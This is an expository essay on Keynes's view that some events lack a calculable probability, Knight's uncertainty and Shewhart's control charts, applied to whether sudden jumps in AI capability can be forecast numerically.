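# Keynes's events outside probability, and whether sudden jumps in AI capability can be forecast with probabilities

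## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. An invented example is a 10% chance of a sudden jump in AI capability by the end of 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. A government or company preparing for such an event needs to know how far it can rely on such a number.

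People doubted such numbers before AI existed. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some future events, nobody has any basis for calculating a probability. Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming, two founders of industrial quality control, took a similar view of changes that reach a stable process from outside. Sudden jumps in AI capability may or may not be events of this kind.

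The 10% can be judged in three ways. It may be meaningless, in which case 40% would have been no worse and a planner needs a way to decide without it. It may be meaningful but inaccurate, as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos light still measures weight. Or it may be meaningful and accurate enough to act on. People who distrust AI forecasts sometimes complain both that the numbers are meaningless and that they have turned out too low, but a meaningless number can't be too low.

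### Three readings of a probability

Probabilities follow the same arithmetic however they are interpreted. Under the standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. So anyone who gives a 10% probability to a jump in AI capability by the end of 2028 must give 90% to no jump by then. The axioms leave open where the 10% comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability, and the forecast has to be assessed differently under each.

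On the frequency reading, a probability is just a proportion. If 51 of every 100 newborns are boys, the probability that a birth is a boy is 0.51. But the period up to the end of 2028 comes only once, so there is no proportion to take. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". His standard makes the 10% meaningless, but it also makes the chance of rain tomorrow meaningless, so it gives no special reason to doubt forecasts about AI.

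A frequentist can also place the single case in a class of similar cases, called the reference class, and use the proportion there. Choosing that class is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man wondering whether he will live to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share of people who reach 80 probably differs among these classes. Similarly, the years to 2028 belong equally to the class of all short periods in AI research and the class of periods of heavy investment in any technology, and jumps may not be equally common in both.

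On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident a person is, and philosophers call it a credence. They usually define it with a bet. A person's credence in an event is 10% if 10 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so a credence about something in 2028 makes as much sense as one about a coin toss.

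The Dutch book argument says that credences should obey the axioms of probability because a forecaster whose credences violate them can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the next jump arriving in 2027, 10% to its arriving in 2028, and only 15% to its arriving in one year or the other. A bettor buys a ticket from the forecaster for 15 cents that pays $1 if the jump arrives in either year, and sells the forecaster a $1 ticket on each single year for 10 cents apiece. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps 5 cents. A forecaster whose credences obey the axioms can't be led into a sure loss this way.

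But the axioms constrain credences very little. A person can assign 99.9% to a jump next Tuesday without violating them. The betting test also assumes that everyone has a single price for every ticket. Someone who would buy only below 3 cents and sell only above 30 has no single credence, and a range may describe her state of mind better. Such a state is called imprecise probability.

On the logical reading, a probability is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, regardless of what anyone thinks. "Given the seismological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade" is a claim of this kind. Keynes was an early champion of this reading, and Rudolf Carnap later developed it most systematically.

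One of Carnap's small examples shows how a probability could be calculated from evidence alone. It has three objects, each of which either has or lacks some property, so there are eight possible arrangements. Carnap gave a quarter of the probability to each possible count (three objects with the property, two, one or none) and split each quarter evenly among the arrangements with that count. At the start, the third object has the property with probability 1/2. Once the first object turns out to have it, that probability rises to 2/3. If Carnap had instead spread the probability evenly over the eight arrangements, the same observation would have left it at 1/2. Logic does not settle which way of spreading the probability is right. The philosopher Frank Ramsey went further and said that he could not discern these logical relations at all, and he developed the degree-of-belief reading instead.

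Of the three readings, the logical one most naturally allows for a conclusion to have no numerical probability, because the evidence may be too thin, or of the wrong kind, to support it to any particular degree. The other two always yield a number, since a person can be pressed to name a price for a bet and a class of past cases always has some proportion in it.

### Priors, calibration and the Brier score

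A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to a jump in AI capability by the end of 2028, then sees a laboratory result that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so her probability becomes 25%. A colleague who interprets the result the same way but started at 1% ends up at about 3%. A third person who started at zero stays there, however much evidence comes in. Someone who has never thought of a possibility in effect has a prior of zero for it.

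Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Ramsey gave the example of a man who judges yellow toadstools unwholesome. The best credence for him to have that any given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of them that are. Calibration is therefore a property of a habit of judgment, and can't be seen in a single forecast.

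The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives the jump a 10% probability, she scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster now gives 10% to each of ten different events, one of which happens. Her average Brier score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.09, and her calibration is perfect. A rival who gave 80% to the event that happened and 2% to each of the others averages about 0.004, because he also knew which one to expect. A third forecaster, who gave 1% to everything, averages 0.098, barely worse than 0.09, even though his probabilities were too low by a factor of ten. It takes many forecasts of rare events for the Brier score to separate a good forecaster from a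 badly overconfident one, and large jumps in AI provide few.

The AI Futures Project faced a case of this in the summer of 2026, when its most aggressive model gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by that November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then published an estimate that Lifland and colleagues read as implying that this speed-up had happened. Events with a 4% chance occur one time in 25, so the miss alone doesn't prove that the model was bad. A run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, had done even worse. But all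 those forecasts covered the same 18 months. If one surprise made AI progress fast, it would have made them all wrong together, so a hundred misses may be little more informative than a handful.

### What counts as a jump

A forecast of a "sudden jump" can't be scored until the term is defined. The most useful definition measures the gain in years of progress at the earlier rate. If an index of AI capability has been rising 10 points a year and then gains 50 points at once, that is a jump of about five years.

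The definition comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of jumps in the history of technology. Where time has passed since the last reading, the researchers subtract it:

size of the jump = (gain since the last reading ÷ old yearly rate) − years since the last reading

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years and calls a jump "large" if it is a hundred years or more. A burst of progress that follows a long stall and only catches up with the old trend doesn't count.

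The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to supply the inputs, including the choice of metric. Suppose successive AI models get each step of a task right 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, which looks like steady improvement. On a 50-step job that allows no mistakes, their success rates are about 0.5%, 8% and 61%, which looks like a leap. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss evidence that all-or-nothing scoring explains many apparent jumps. They also point out that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one people care about. A customer who needs the whole job done, for example, cares little about the success rate on single steps.

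Real data series diverge just as much. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of public discoveries up to August 2026, reports that the encryption library OpenSSL had 6 disclosed security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, had gained an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and showed no sign of acceleration. Even within software security, the trend depends on what one counts. One tracking firm found that disclosures in the first half of 2026 were up 45% on the previous six months, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit was up only 10%. Counts of discoveries also don't measure capability directly. METR suggests that they may have risen partly because people spent so much money looking for flaws.

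The spacing of the readings can also create a jump. For example, an index might stand at 100, 110, 120, 135, 155 and 180 in six successive years. Someone who reads it every year, and each time recalculates the trend from all the earlier readings, always finds it less than a year ahead of trend. Someone who has only the first, third and last readings sees growth of 10 points a year and then 60 points in three years, which puts the last reading three years ahead of trend. AI developers release models at irregular intervals, so gaps like this are common. AI Impacts tries to guard against the problem by calling a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, rather than from a line through a few scattered points.

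Whether a reading counts as a jump also depends on the trend line it is compared with. If an index has gone 10, 20, 40 in successive years and now reaches 80, it is exactly on a trend of yearly doubling, but more than a year and a half ahead of a straight line drawn from the first reading to the third. The choice matters for historical data too. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the land speed record when it used a single straight line, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it used several separate lines. For AI, the choice is unsettled. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set out seven candidate shapes for the trend in capabilities, including a constant rate, an exponential, and separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't.

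Most of these trends measure progress over calendar time, but progress can also be measured against the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with these inputs, but they don't assume the rise will be smooth over time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability could rise suddenly while staying on trend for the effort spent. "Jump" here means a jump relative to calendar time, since a date like 2028 refers to calendar time, but someone who denies that jumps will happen may mean jumps relative to inputs.

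So the original forecast was incomplete. To be scored, it would need to name the index, the trend line, the readings used to fit that line and the size of the gain. For example, it could give a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one yearly reading of a particular index will be as high as, or higher than, the value that a straight line fitted to its 2022 to 2026 readings predicts for five years later.

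### Three things a forecast can be about

The tidied-up version is a forecast of a jump of a given size, whatever its cause, but people who talk about sudden advances in AI often mean something else.

People who ask about sudden jumps sometimes mean a named jump, such as solving a particular problem by a particular date. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates its proof to 20 November 2026 and credits it to an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models. Anyone who in January had given a probability to an AI-assisted proof by the end of the year could have scored that forecast the day the proof arrived. The useful evidence for a named jump is specific: how AI systems do on neighbouring problems, how performance on that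 kind of task has grown with model size, and what specialists think stands in the way.

Details like these matter less for forecasting a jump of a given size than a record of how often such jumps have happened. An insurer can price fire cover for a town without knowing which house will burn. But the record has to be a fair sample, and AI Impacts warns that its own collection is not one, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. The record also has to come from conditions similar enough to today's, which is the reference class problem again.

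Sometimes people mean a jump of a kind that nobody has thought of. No one can write a betting ticket for it or design an experiment to test for it specifically, because no one can describe it. This is called unawareness. It differs from giving a known route to a jump a low probability, such as 0.1%, because a person who has never thought of the route has no probability to revise when evidence arrives.

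A numerical forecast can cover jumps in capability whose causes no one has imagined. If the forecast is about size, a five-year jump counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a jump of that size, then lists every cause she can think of and gives 4% to a jump from anything on the list. By the addition rule, she has given 6% to a jump from causes not on it. Studying the listed causes can improve the 4%, but not the 6%. If anything can support the 6%, it is the record of how often surprises of any sort have produced jumps that big.

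## What Keynes wrote about events without a calculable probability

The forecaster who gives a 6% probability to jumps from causes she can't list assumes that her evidence supports some number. Keynes thought that for many conclusions the evidence doesn't support any number. He argued this at length in a 1921 book on the logic of probability and returned to it in a 1937 article on economics. The version of his view that circulates today doesn't match either text very well.

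### The list of three domains

A popular online encyclopaedia article on quality control credits Keynes with identifying three domains of probability: frequencies, degrees of belief, and events that lie outside any description in terms of probability. The article places the outside changes that concerned Shewhart and Deming, which it calls special causes, in the third domain. Its only support is a reference to Keynes's 1921 book, without a page number.

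In chapter III of *A Treatise on Probability*, which covers measurement, Keynes (1921) listed four possible explanations for cases in which nobody can put a number on a probability. There may be no probability at all. The probability may share no common unit with others, so that no number fits it. A number may exist that people can never find out. Or a number may exist that people could find out in principle, though they sometimes fail in practice.

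Keynes rejected both explanations that assume a numerical probability exists but is unknown. He accepted that people can miss what their evidence supports because they reason badly, but he denied that evidence they don't have could determine a numerical probability based on the evidence they do have. New evidence produces a new probability rather than revealing the old one. For example, a railway passenger may say she doesn't know the probability of dying in an accident until she has seen the accident statistics, but those statistics are new evidence and give her a new probability.

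That left him with two options, "no probability at all" and "no common unit". He found it hard to believe that evidence and conclusion have no logical relation whatever in these cases, so the remaining question was whether to call that relation a probability. He called this "partly a matter of definition" and chose the wider use of the word because he thought the narrower one inconvenient and somewhat arbitrary. Keynes therefore considered and rejected the option in chapter III that comes closest to the third domain.

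The other two domains don't fit Keynes's view either, because he held the logical reading of probability. He also wrote of propositions rather than events, except when discussing other writers. On his theory, a probability relates a conclusion to a body of evidence, much as a distance relates two places, so no event is outside probability in itself. A jump in AI capability by 2028 might have no numerical probability given what a newspaper reader knows, but have one given what the engineers in a laboratory know.

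### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes wrote *a/h* for the probability of a conclusion *a* on evidence *h*. This probability can be given a number when the evidence divides the possibilities into alternatives that are equally probable, exclude one another and leave nothing out. If there are two such alternatives, each with probability A, then A + A equals certainty, which counts as 1, so A is 1/2. With six, as with a fair die, each has probability 1/6. Where the evidence doesn't divide the possibilities this way, Keynes saw no unit for measuring the probability.

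Sometimes we can still rank probabilities. If a painting turns out to have marks typical of a certain artist, it is more probable that the artist painted it, but Keynes thought it meaningless to say that this is two or three times more probable. A walker caught in a thunderstorm has a lower chance of getting home alive than before, but unless she knows the statistics of death by lightning, there is no definite amount by which it is lower.

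In other cases, probabilities cannot even be ranked. Keynes imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation with a wider scope. He saw no way to say which generalisation is the most probable. His best-known example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to argue that rain can be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. He thought it sensible in such a case to decide on a whim and waste no time debating it.

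*A new approach for imprecise probabilities* (2024) models the umbrella problem with an interval instead of a single probability of rain. The interval widens as the barometer and the glance at the sky become less reliable. When it extends far enough on both sides of one half, the calculation doesn't determine whether to take the umbrella, and the decision depends on the walker's attitude to uncertainty.

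Keynes illustrated his theory with a diagram in which point O stands for impossibility, point I stands for certainty, and every probability lies on some path between them. One path holds all the numerical probabilities, including A. If two probabilities lie on the same path, the one nearer to I is greater. Two probabilities cannot be ranked if no route between them moves steadily towards I or steadily towards O. The points V, X, Y and U are non-numerical. V is less than A. X and Y are both greater than V, but they cannot be ranked against each other or against A. U cannot be ranked against any other non-numerical point in the diagram.

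In a rough model of the map, A is 50%, V is 10–30%, X is 45–80%, Y is 40–90% and U is 5–95%, and one probability is greater than another only if its whole range is higher. V is then lower than A, X and Y, but those three can't be ranked against each other, and U can't be ranked against any of the others. If the probability of a jump by 2028 is like V, a forecaster can correctly say that a jump is less likely than heads on a coin toss, even though no single number is correct. If it is like U, she can't say which is more likely.

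Although people name numbers for such events every day and back them with money, Keynes used the London insurance market to argue that an insurer's price shows only that he thinks the risk is smaller than the premium. In August 1912, brokers at Lloyd's would insure against Woodrow Wilson's winning the American presidency at 60%, William Howard Taft's at 30% and Theodore Roosevelt's at 20%. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three would make a 10% profit whoever won, without having to believe any of the figures. When the steamship *Waratah* disappeared off South Africa, reinsurance rates moved between 75%, 83% and 78% as search ships left port and wreckage turned up. Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always have agreed on such figures.

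The Lloyd's examples prove less than Keynes wanted. They show that market prices needn't match anyone's probabilities, but not that a careful person has no probability to report. Ramsey later proposed measuring degrees of belief with bets designed for the purpose.

Keynes's court case is closer to how people produce numbers for rare events. A newspaper ran a beauty contest in which readers chose 50 finalists and a judge was to pick 12 winners. One finalist sued because she hadn't had a reasonable chance to attend the final selection. An appeal judge reasoned that her average chance of a prize was about one in four. But she had come top in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who hadn't. Her chance also depended on the contest judge's personal taste, and nobody could say how much either factor mattered. As Keynes read the case, the court got its 12/50 by ignoring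 part of the evidence. A forecaster who counts past jumps per decade and ignores everything she knows about current AI systems gets her number the same way. That number may be useful, but it isn't the probability given all her evidence.

### Why ignorance does not supply a number

Keynes showed that the Principle of Indifference leads to contradictions. This was his name for the rule that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one over another. If a book's colour is unknown, there is no reason to favour "red" over "not red", so the rule gives red a probability of 50%. By the same reasoning, it gives black and blue 50% each, so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 150%.

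When the quantity is continuous, a defender cannot as easily answer that the alternatives were badly chosen. Keynes took an example from the German scholar Johannes von Kries. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance, the space that a given mass takes up, lies between 1 and 3. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a probability of 1/2 that the volume lies between 1 and 2. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. Spreading the probability evenly over the range of densities instead puts half of it between 2/3 and 1, which corresponds to volumes between 1 and 1.5. The same ignorance therefore gives a probability of 1/2 both to a volume below 2 and to a volume below 1.5.

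The same numbers work for AI. Suppose all anyone knows is that the average wait between jumps is somewhere from one to three years. The average rate is then somewhere from one third of a jump a year to one a year. An even spread over the wait and an even spread over the rate give different answers:

| Statement | Even spread over the wait | Even spread over the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The average wait is under 1.5 years | 25% | 50% |
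| The average wait is under 2 years | 50% | 75% |
| At least one jump comes in the next year | 41% | 48% |

The last row assumes that jumps arrive at random at a steady average rate. The gap in that row is small because the range is narrow. If the average wait could be anything from 1 to 100 years, spreading probability evenly over the wait gives a 4% chance of a jump in the next year, while spreading it evenly over the rate gives 37%.

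One possible solution is to find the correct scale. Keynes discussed an 1892 proposal by A. Nitsche to count the smallest physically distinguishable intervals and treat them as equally probable. He replied that this might be just another convention of measurement. Another possible solution is a rule that gives the same answer on either scale. An even spread over the logarithm of the wait does this, because switching from waits to rates only reverses the logarithm's sign. For a range of 1 to 100 years, it gives a 17% chance of a jump in the next year. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys worked on rules that are unaffected by such changes of scale. In *Theory of Probability* (Jeffreys, 1948), he reported that he had one for large parts of statistics, though he wasn't satisfied that it was the only such rule or the best. The choice of range also needs a justification, because raising the longest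 possible wait from 100 to 1,000 years lowers the chance from 17% to 12%.

The paradox shows that ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. This is a serious problem for a forecaster who says 10% because they have no idea how likely a jump is. It matters much less when the forecaster has good data on past jumps, because evidence about the actual rate gradually outweighs the choice of starting probability.

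### How much evidence there is, and how steady

Two forecasts can give the same probability but rest on very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of an argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Keynes compared two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but it has more weight for the first urn. If someone draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back, the probability of drawing white next stays at 1/2 for the first urn but rises for the second. Similarly, a 10% forecast of a jump in AI capability by 2028 may be one that next month's news will hardly change, or one that a single result could triple.

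Weight can't replace probability, though. Keynes denied that an argument with more weight is "more likely to be right", since each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. He was also unsure that weight had much practical use. Gathering more evidence before acting seems sensible, but he could find no clear principle for when to stop. For someone preparing for AI jumps, low weight is at least a reason to ask what would be lost by waiting for more evidence.

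In chapter 33 of the *Treatise*, Keynes asked when past frequencies justify a prediction. He thought a large number of cases wasn't enough. For example, the proportion of male births in nineteenth-century England is, alone, weak evidence of the proportion in Cambridge next year. Keynes said the statistician should divide the births by date, season, district, parents' class and so on, and check that the proportion stays about the same in every division. He called a series "non-statistical" if its frequencies were chaotic rather than stable across such divisions.

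This part of the book is closest to the quality-control idea of a process not in statistical control. Keynes also warned that the supposedly permanent causes behind social statistics are always changing a little and may change radically at any moment. He saw that the reference class problem may have no solution, in which case statistical induction can't give the probability.

A forecaster can apply this check to AI jumps by dividing the record of past jumps by decade, field and measure of progress, and seeing whether they are about equally common in each. If they aren't, the overall frequency is a poor basis for a forecast. But calling a series "non-statistical" means only that one method of finding probabilities fails for it. Keynes did not write that a conclusion about such a series has no probability of any kind.

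### The 1937 article

Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) answered critics of his economics and accused earlier economists of treating future risks as if an actuary could compute them. He countered with examples of increasing uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, because the probabilities are known. Life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in society in 1970. For these, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever ..."

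The invention example is the most relevant to AI. An invention becomes obsolete when something better replaces it, so forecasting its obsolescence partly means forecasting the next advance. But Keynes gave no separate argument about inventions, since his subject was why people hold money and why investment swings so widely.

People have to act anyway, and Keynes described three conventions they use. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests, and so ignore changes whose character they don't know. They assume that current prices correctly sum up future prospects until something new turns up. And they copy the majority, on the theory that other people may be better informed. AI forecasters use similar methods when they extend a trend line, infer expectations from share prices, or average many people's forecasts. Keynes expected views formed in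 this way to stay calm for long periods and then change suddenly and violently, because they rest on so little evidence. He would therefore not have given much weight to agreement among forecasters.

The 1937 claim can be read in two ways. If "calculable" means "numerical", Keynes was repeating the *Treatise*, and the prospect of war could still have had a probability that allowed some comparisons. Someone could reasonably have thought war more likely in 1937 than in 1927 without having a number for either year. If "We simply do not know" also rules out comparisons, the claim is stronger. The wording favours the milder reading, because Keynes denied only a *calculable* probability with a *scientific* basis. But he didn't mention the logical theory of the *Treatise* in this passage, so we can't tell from the article alone whether he still held it.

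### Whether Keynes gave up his theory

Scholars disagree about this, and much of the disagreement concerns Ramsey. *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023) collects the evidence. In January 1922, just after Ramsey's first review of the *Treatise*, Keynes wrote to the philosopher C. D. Broad that Ramsey and other young men in Cambridge could raise very damaging criticisms, but that he was confident they were wrong. By 1926 he was telling his German translator that much of the book was unsatisfactory and that the final theory might differ considerably from his own.

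In a 1931 essay, written after Ramsey's death, Keynes accepted that probability concerns degrees of belief, not objective relations between propositions, and that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping those degrees consistent. He called the basis of these degrees part of "our human outfit", perhaps a product of natural selection. "So far I yield to Ramsey", he wrote, but he added that Ramsey had not quite managed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general.

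Jeffreys wrote in 1947 that Keynes's distinctive contribution had been the idea that probabilities are only partially ordered, meaning that some can't be compared with each other, and that Keynes "withdrew it" in the essay on Ramsey. Jeffreys was not neutral, since partial ordering contradicted the first axiom of his own theory. His reading has some support, because the calculus that Keynes now accepted as the standard of consistency normally works with numbers. But the passage that Gerrard quotes contains no such withdrawal. Gerrard points out that Keynes didn't mention Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets, and infers that Keynes saw no need to give up non-numerical probabilities.

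Other scholars are similarly divided over how far Keynes changed his theory of probability. Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell argue that he kept it largely intact. Bradley Bateman argues that he changed it twice, first to degrees of belief and then, around 1938, to a mixed view that used frequencies for physical phenomena and degrees of belief for economics. Jochen Runde and John Davis take a middle position, arguing that Keynes dropped the logical relations but still thought many probabilities can be compared but not measured numerically. Gerrard sees a gradual change, in which Keynes took from Ramsey an interest in how people reason sensibly with vague knowledge.

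The middle position fits the texts best. It assumes Keynes meant "I yield", and it explains how he could still write six years later that some matters have no calculable probability. But it also weakens that claim. In 1921 Keynes treated the lack of a number as a fact about what the evidence supports. If probability is instead a matter of human belief, the claim needs an explanation of why a person with a definite degree of belief about a new invention is making a mistake, and Keynes never gave one.

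### Knight's version

The American economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), published the same year as the *Treatise*, but he used it to explain why profit exists. If business people knew the probability of every outcome, they could average their losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Competition would then bring prices down to cost, leaving no profit. Knight concluded that profit must depend on uncertainty that nobody can measure.

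Gerrard (2022) describes the three kinds of probability that Knight recognised in *The Road Less Travelled*. The first follows from equal chances, as in a game of dice. The second comes from statistics on similar cases, such as fires in buildings. The third is an estimate about a situation so unusual that it can't validly be grouped with others, such as a firm's decision to expand its factory. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for this third kind, now called Knightian uncertainty.

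Knight, then, looks at whether there are enough similar cases, while Keynes looks at what the whole body of evidence supports. They also differ on confidence. Knight's businessman makes an estimate and then estimates the probability that it is correct. Keynes thought that weight could not be turned into such a probability, and Gerrard considers the difference deep enough to rule out combining the two theories. But Knight called the difference between statistics and estimates one of degree only. On his account, AI jumps could be partly measurable, depending on how closely past jumps resemble future ones.

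### The strongest and weakest forms of the third domain

At most, Keynes's texts support the claim that for some conclusions, all the evidence anyone has justifies no particular number and doesn't even settle whether the conclusion is more likely than not. Anyone who names a figure is choosing on a whim, like the walker with the umbrella. The 1937 list includes the obsolescence of a new invention, so a sudden jump in AI is a natural candidate. If it qualifies, a 10% chance by 2028 would be no better justified than 40%. Such a conclusion still isn't outside probability altogether, because in the theory of the *Treatise* it lies somewhere between impossibility and certainty, and new evidence could give it a number.

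The weakest claim is that nobody can calculate a single number from the evidence now available. Forecasters may still be able to set bounds on the probability or compare it with others. Whatever the evidence, a jump by the end of 2028 is at least as likely as a jump by the end of 2027, because any jump that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. A forecaster might also have good grounds for thinking a jump by the end of 2028 less likely than heads on a coin toss, without having any for preferring an estimate of 10% to one of 12%.

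## What Shewhart and Deming wrote about special causes

The online encyclopaedia article puts special causes in Keynes's supposed third domain. The idea comes from manufacturing, where Shewhart and Deming used it to help engineers decide when to look for a fault. Both men also wrote about the limits of using statistics to predict the future, but their arguments are narrower than the one the article attributes to their school.

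### The factory problem

Shewhart worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which developed equipment for the American telephone network. His *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) compares a manufacturer to a marksman who aims at a bull's-eye and often misses. Pieces made to the same design are never identical, and finding out why costs money, so the manufacturer has to decide how much of the variation to leave to chance.

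Shewhart asked his readers to write the letter *a* over and over. No two come out alike, because the paper, the pencil and many unknown influences affect them. But one person's letters vary within a certain range and can be told apart from another person's. He called a process "controlled" if people can use past experience to predict, within limits, how it will vary. By predicting within limits, he meant stating, at least roughly, the probability that a result will fall within those limits.

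Shewhart pointed out that few people would bet much on the price of their favourite stock in thirty years' time, though they would readily bet on the share of heads in a hundred coin tosses on that same day. (Keynes used a similar example six years later, the price of copper in twenty years.) Shewhart concluded that some systems of unknown causes are steady, like the coin tosses, and others aren't. Death rates at a given age were one of his examples of a steady system.

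Common causes are the many small influences that are always present in a factory. A special cause, which Shewhart called an assignable cause, is something extra, like a worn tool or a bad batch of metal. He assumed that engineers can find and remove special causes until only the steady variation remains. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), Shewhart defined an assignable cause as one that can be found by experiment at a cost no greater than the value of finding it. So a fault may stop counting as a special cause if it becomes more expensive to find. A cause can meet this definition even if it was foreseen.

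### How a control chart works

Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 so that engineers would know when to look for a special cause. Suppose a factory tests 400 fuses every week.

1. The manager collects a baseline. Over 25 weeks, an average of 16 fuses a week fail, which is 4%.
2. She draws a line across the chart at the mean, 16.
3. She works out how much the weekly count would vary if every fuse had the same 4% chance of failing. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.9.
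4. She draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, at about 27.8 and 4.2.
5. She plots each new week. One week 24 fuses fail, half as many again as usual, but the point is inside the limits and she leaves the process alone.
6. In another week 31 fail. This is a signal, so she looks for something that changed that week and finds that the factory had switched to a new batch of wire.

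One of Shewhart's charts covered a year's production of a type of telephone apparatus. On average, 1.1% of the pieces were defective, and the upper limit was 2.5%. The defect rate exceeded that limit in May (3.0%) and October (2.8%), and engineers later found at least some of the causes.

The order of the data affects whether a chart reveals special causes. Shewhart had 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material. He averaged them in groups of four, in the order of production, and several averages fell outside the limits. When he wrote the same measurements on chips, mixed them in a bowl and charted them in the order drawn, no averages fell outside the limits. The causes had acted only at times during production, and shuffling spread their effects evenly over the chart.

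The manager can err by searching for a cause that isn't there or by missing one that is. Wider limits make the first error less likely and the second more likely. In the fuse example, she would search needlessly about once in five years with limits at three standard deviations, and about three times a year with limits at two. If a fault raised the true failure rate from 4% to 6%, she would have a 23% chance of detecting it in any one week with the wider limits and a 53% chance with the narrower ones.

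### Why Shewhart relied on practice

Shewhart chose three standard deviations from experience, not from a theorem. He said that the limits should balance the cost of needless searches against the cost of missed faults, and that in his experience three standard deviations was about right. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev proved that at least 8/9 of any distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. For a normal distribution, the share is 99.7%. The same limits could therefore cause needless searches 0.3% of the time if the distribution is normal, or up to 11% of the time if it isn't, and the engineer usually doesn't know its shape.

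He later gave two more reasons for not calculating exact probabilities. The calculation assumes that the process is already in control, which is rarely true when engineers start charting it. It also gives only the probability of searching for a special cause when there is none, and not the probability of finding one when it exists, which Shewhart thought mattered more until the process was in control.

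Shewhart's evidence was that the charts worked. For about thirty kinds of telephone part, the proportion in control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by late 1926 as engineers removed causes they found with the charts, and defects fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. Shewhart also called this evidence one-sided, because it showed that engineers could find causes when points fell outside the limits, but not that there was nothing to find when points stayed inside. The insulation study supplied some of the missing evidence. After the researchers had removed several causes, every point in a new series stayed inside the limits, and considerable further work found no more.

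### Belief that nobody can measure

In his 1939 book, Shewhart divided knowledge into evidence, a prediction, and a degree of belief in that prediction. If someone says it will rain the day after tomorrow, others can check her prediction, but they learn little from it until they hear her evidence. In Postulate II, Shewhart stated that there is an objective degree of rational belief in a prediction, which depends on how the prediction relates to the evidence. A belief can therefore be reasonable even if the prediction turns out to be false.

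This is close to Keynes's view that a probability relates a conclusion to a body of evidence, but nothing in these passages suggests that Shewhart got it from Keynes. When he discusses the postulate, Shewhart refers readers to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, and the two books he recommended on probability in 1931 were by T. C. Fry and J. L. Coolidge.

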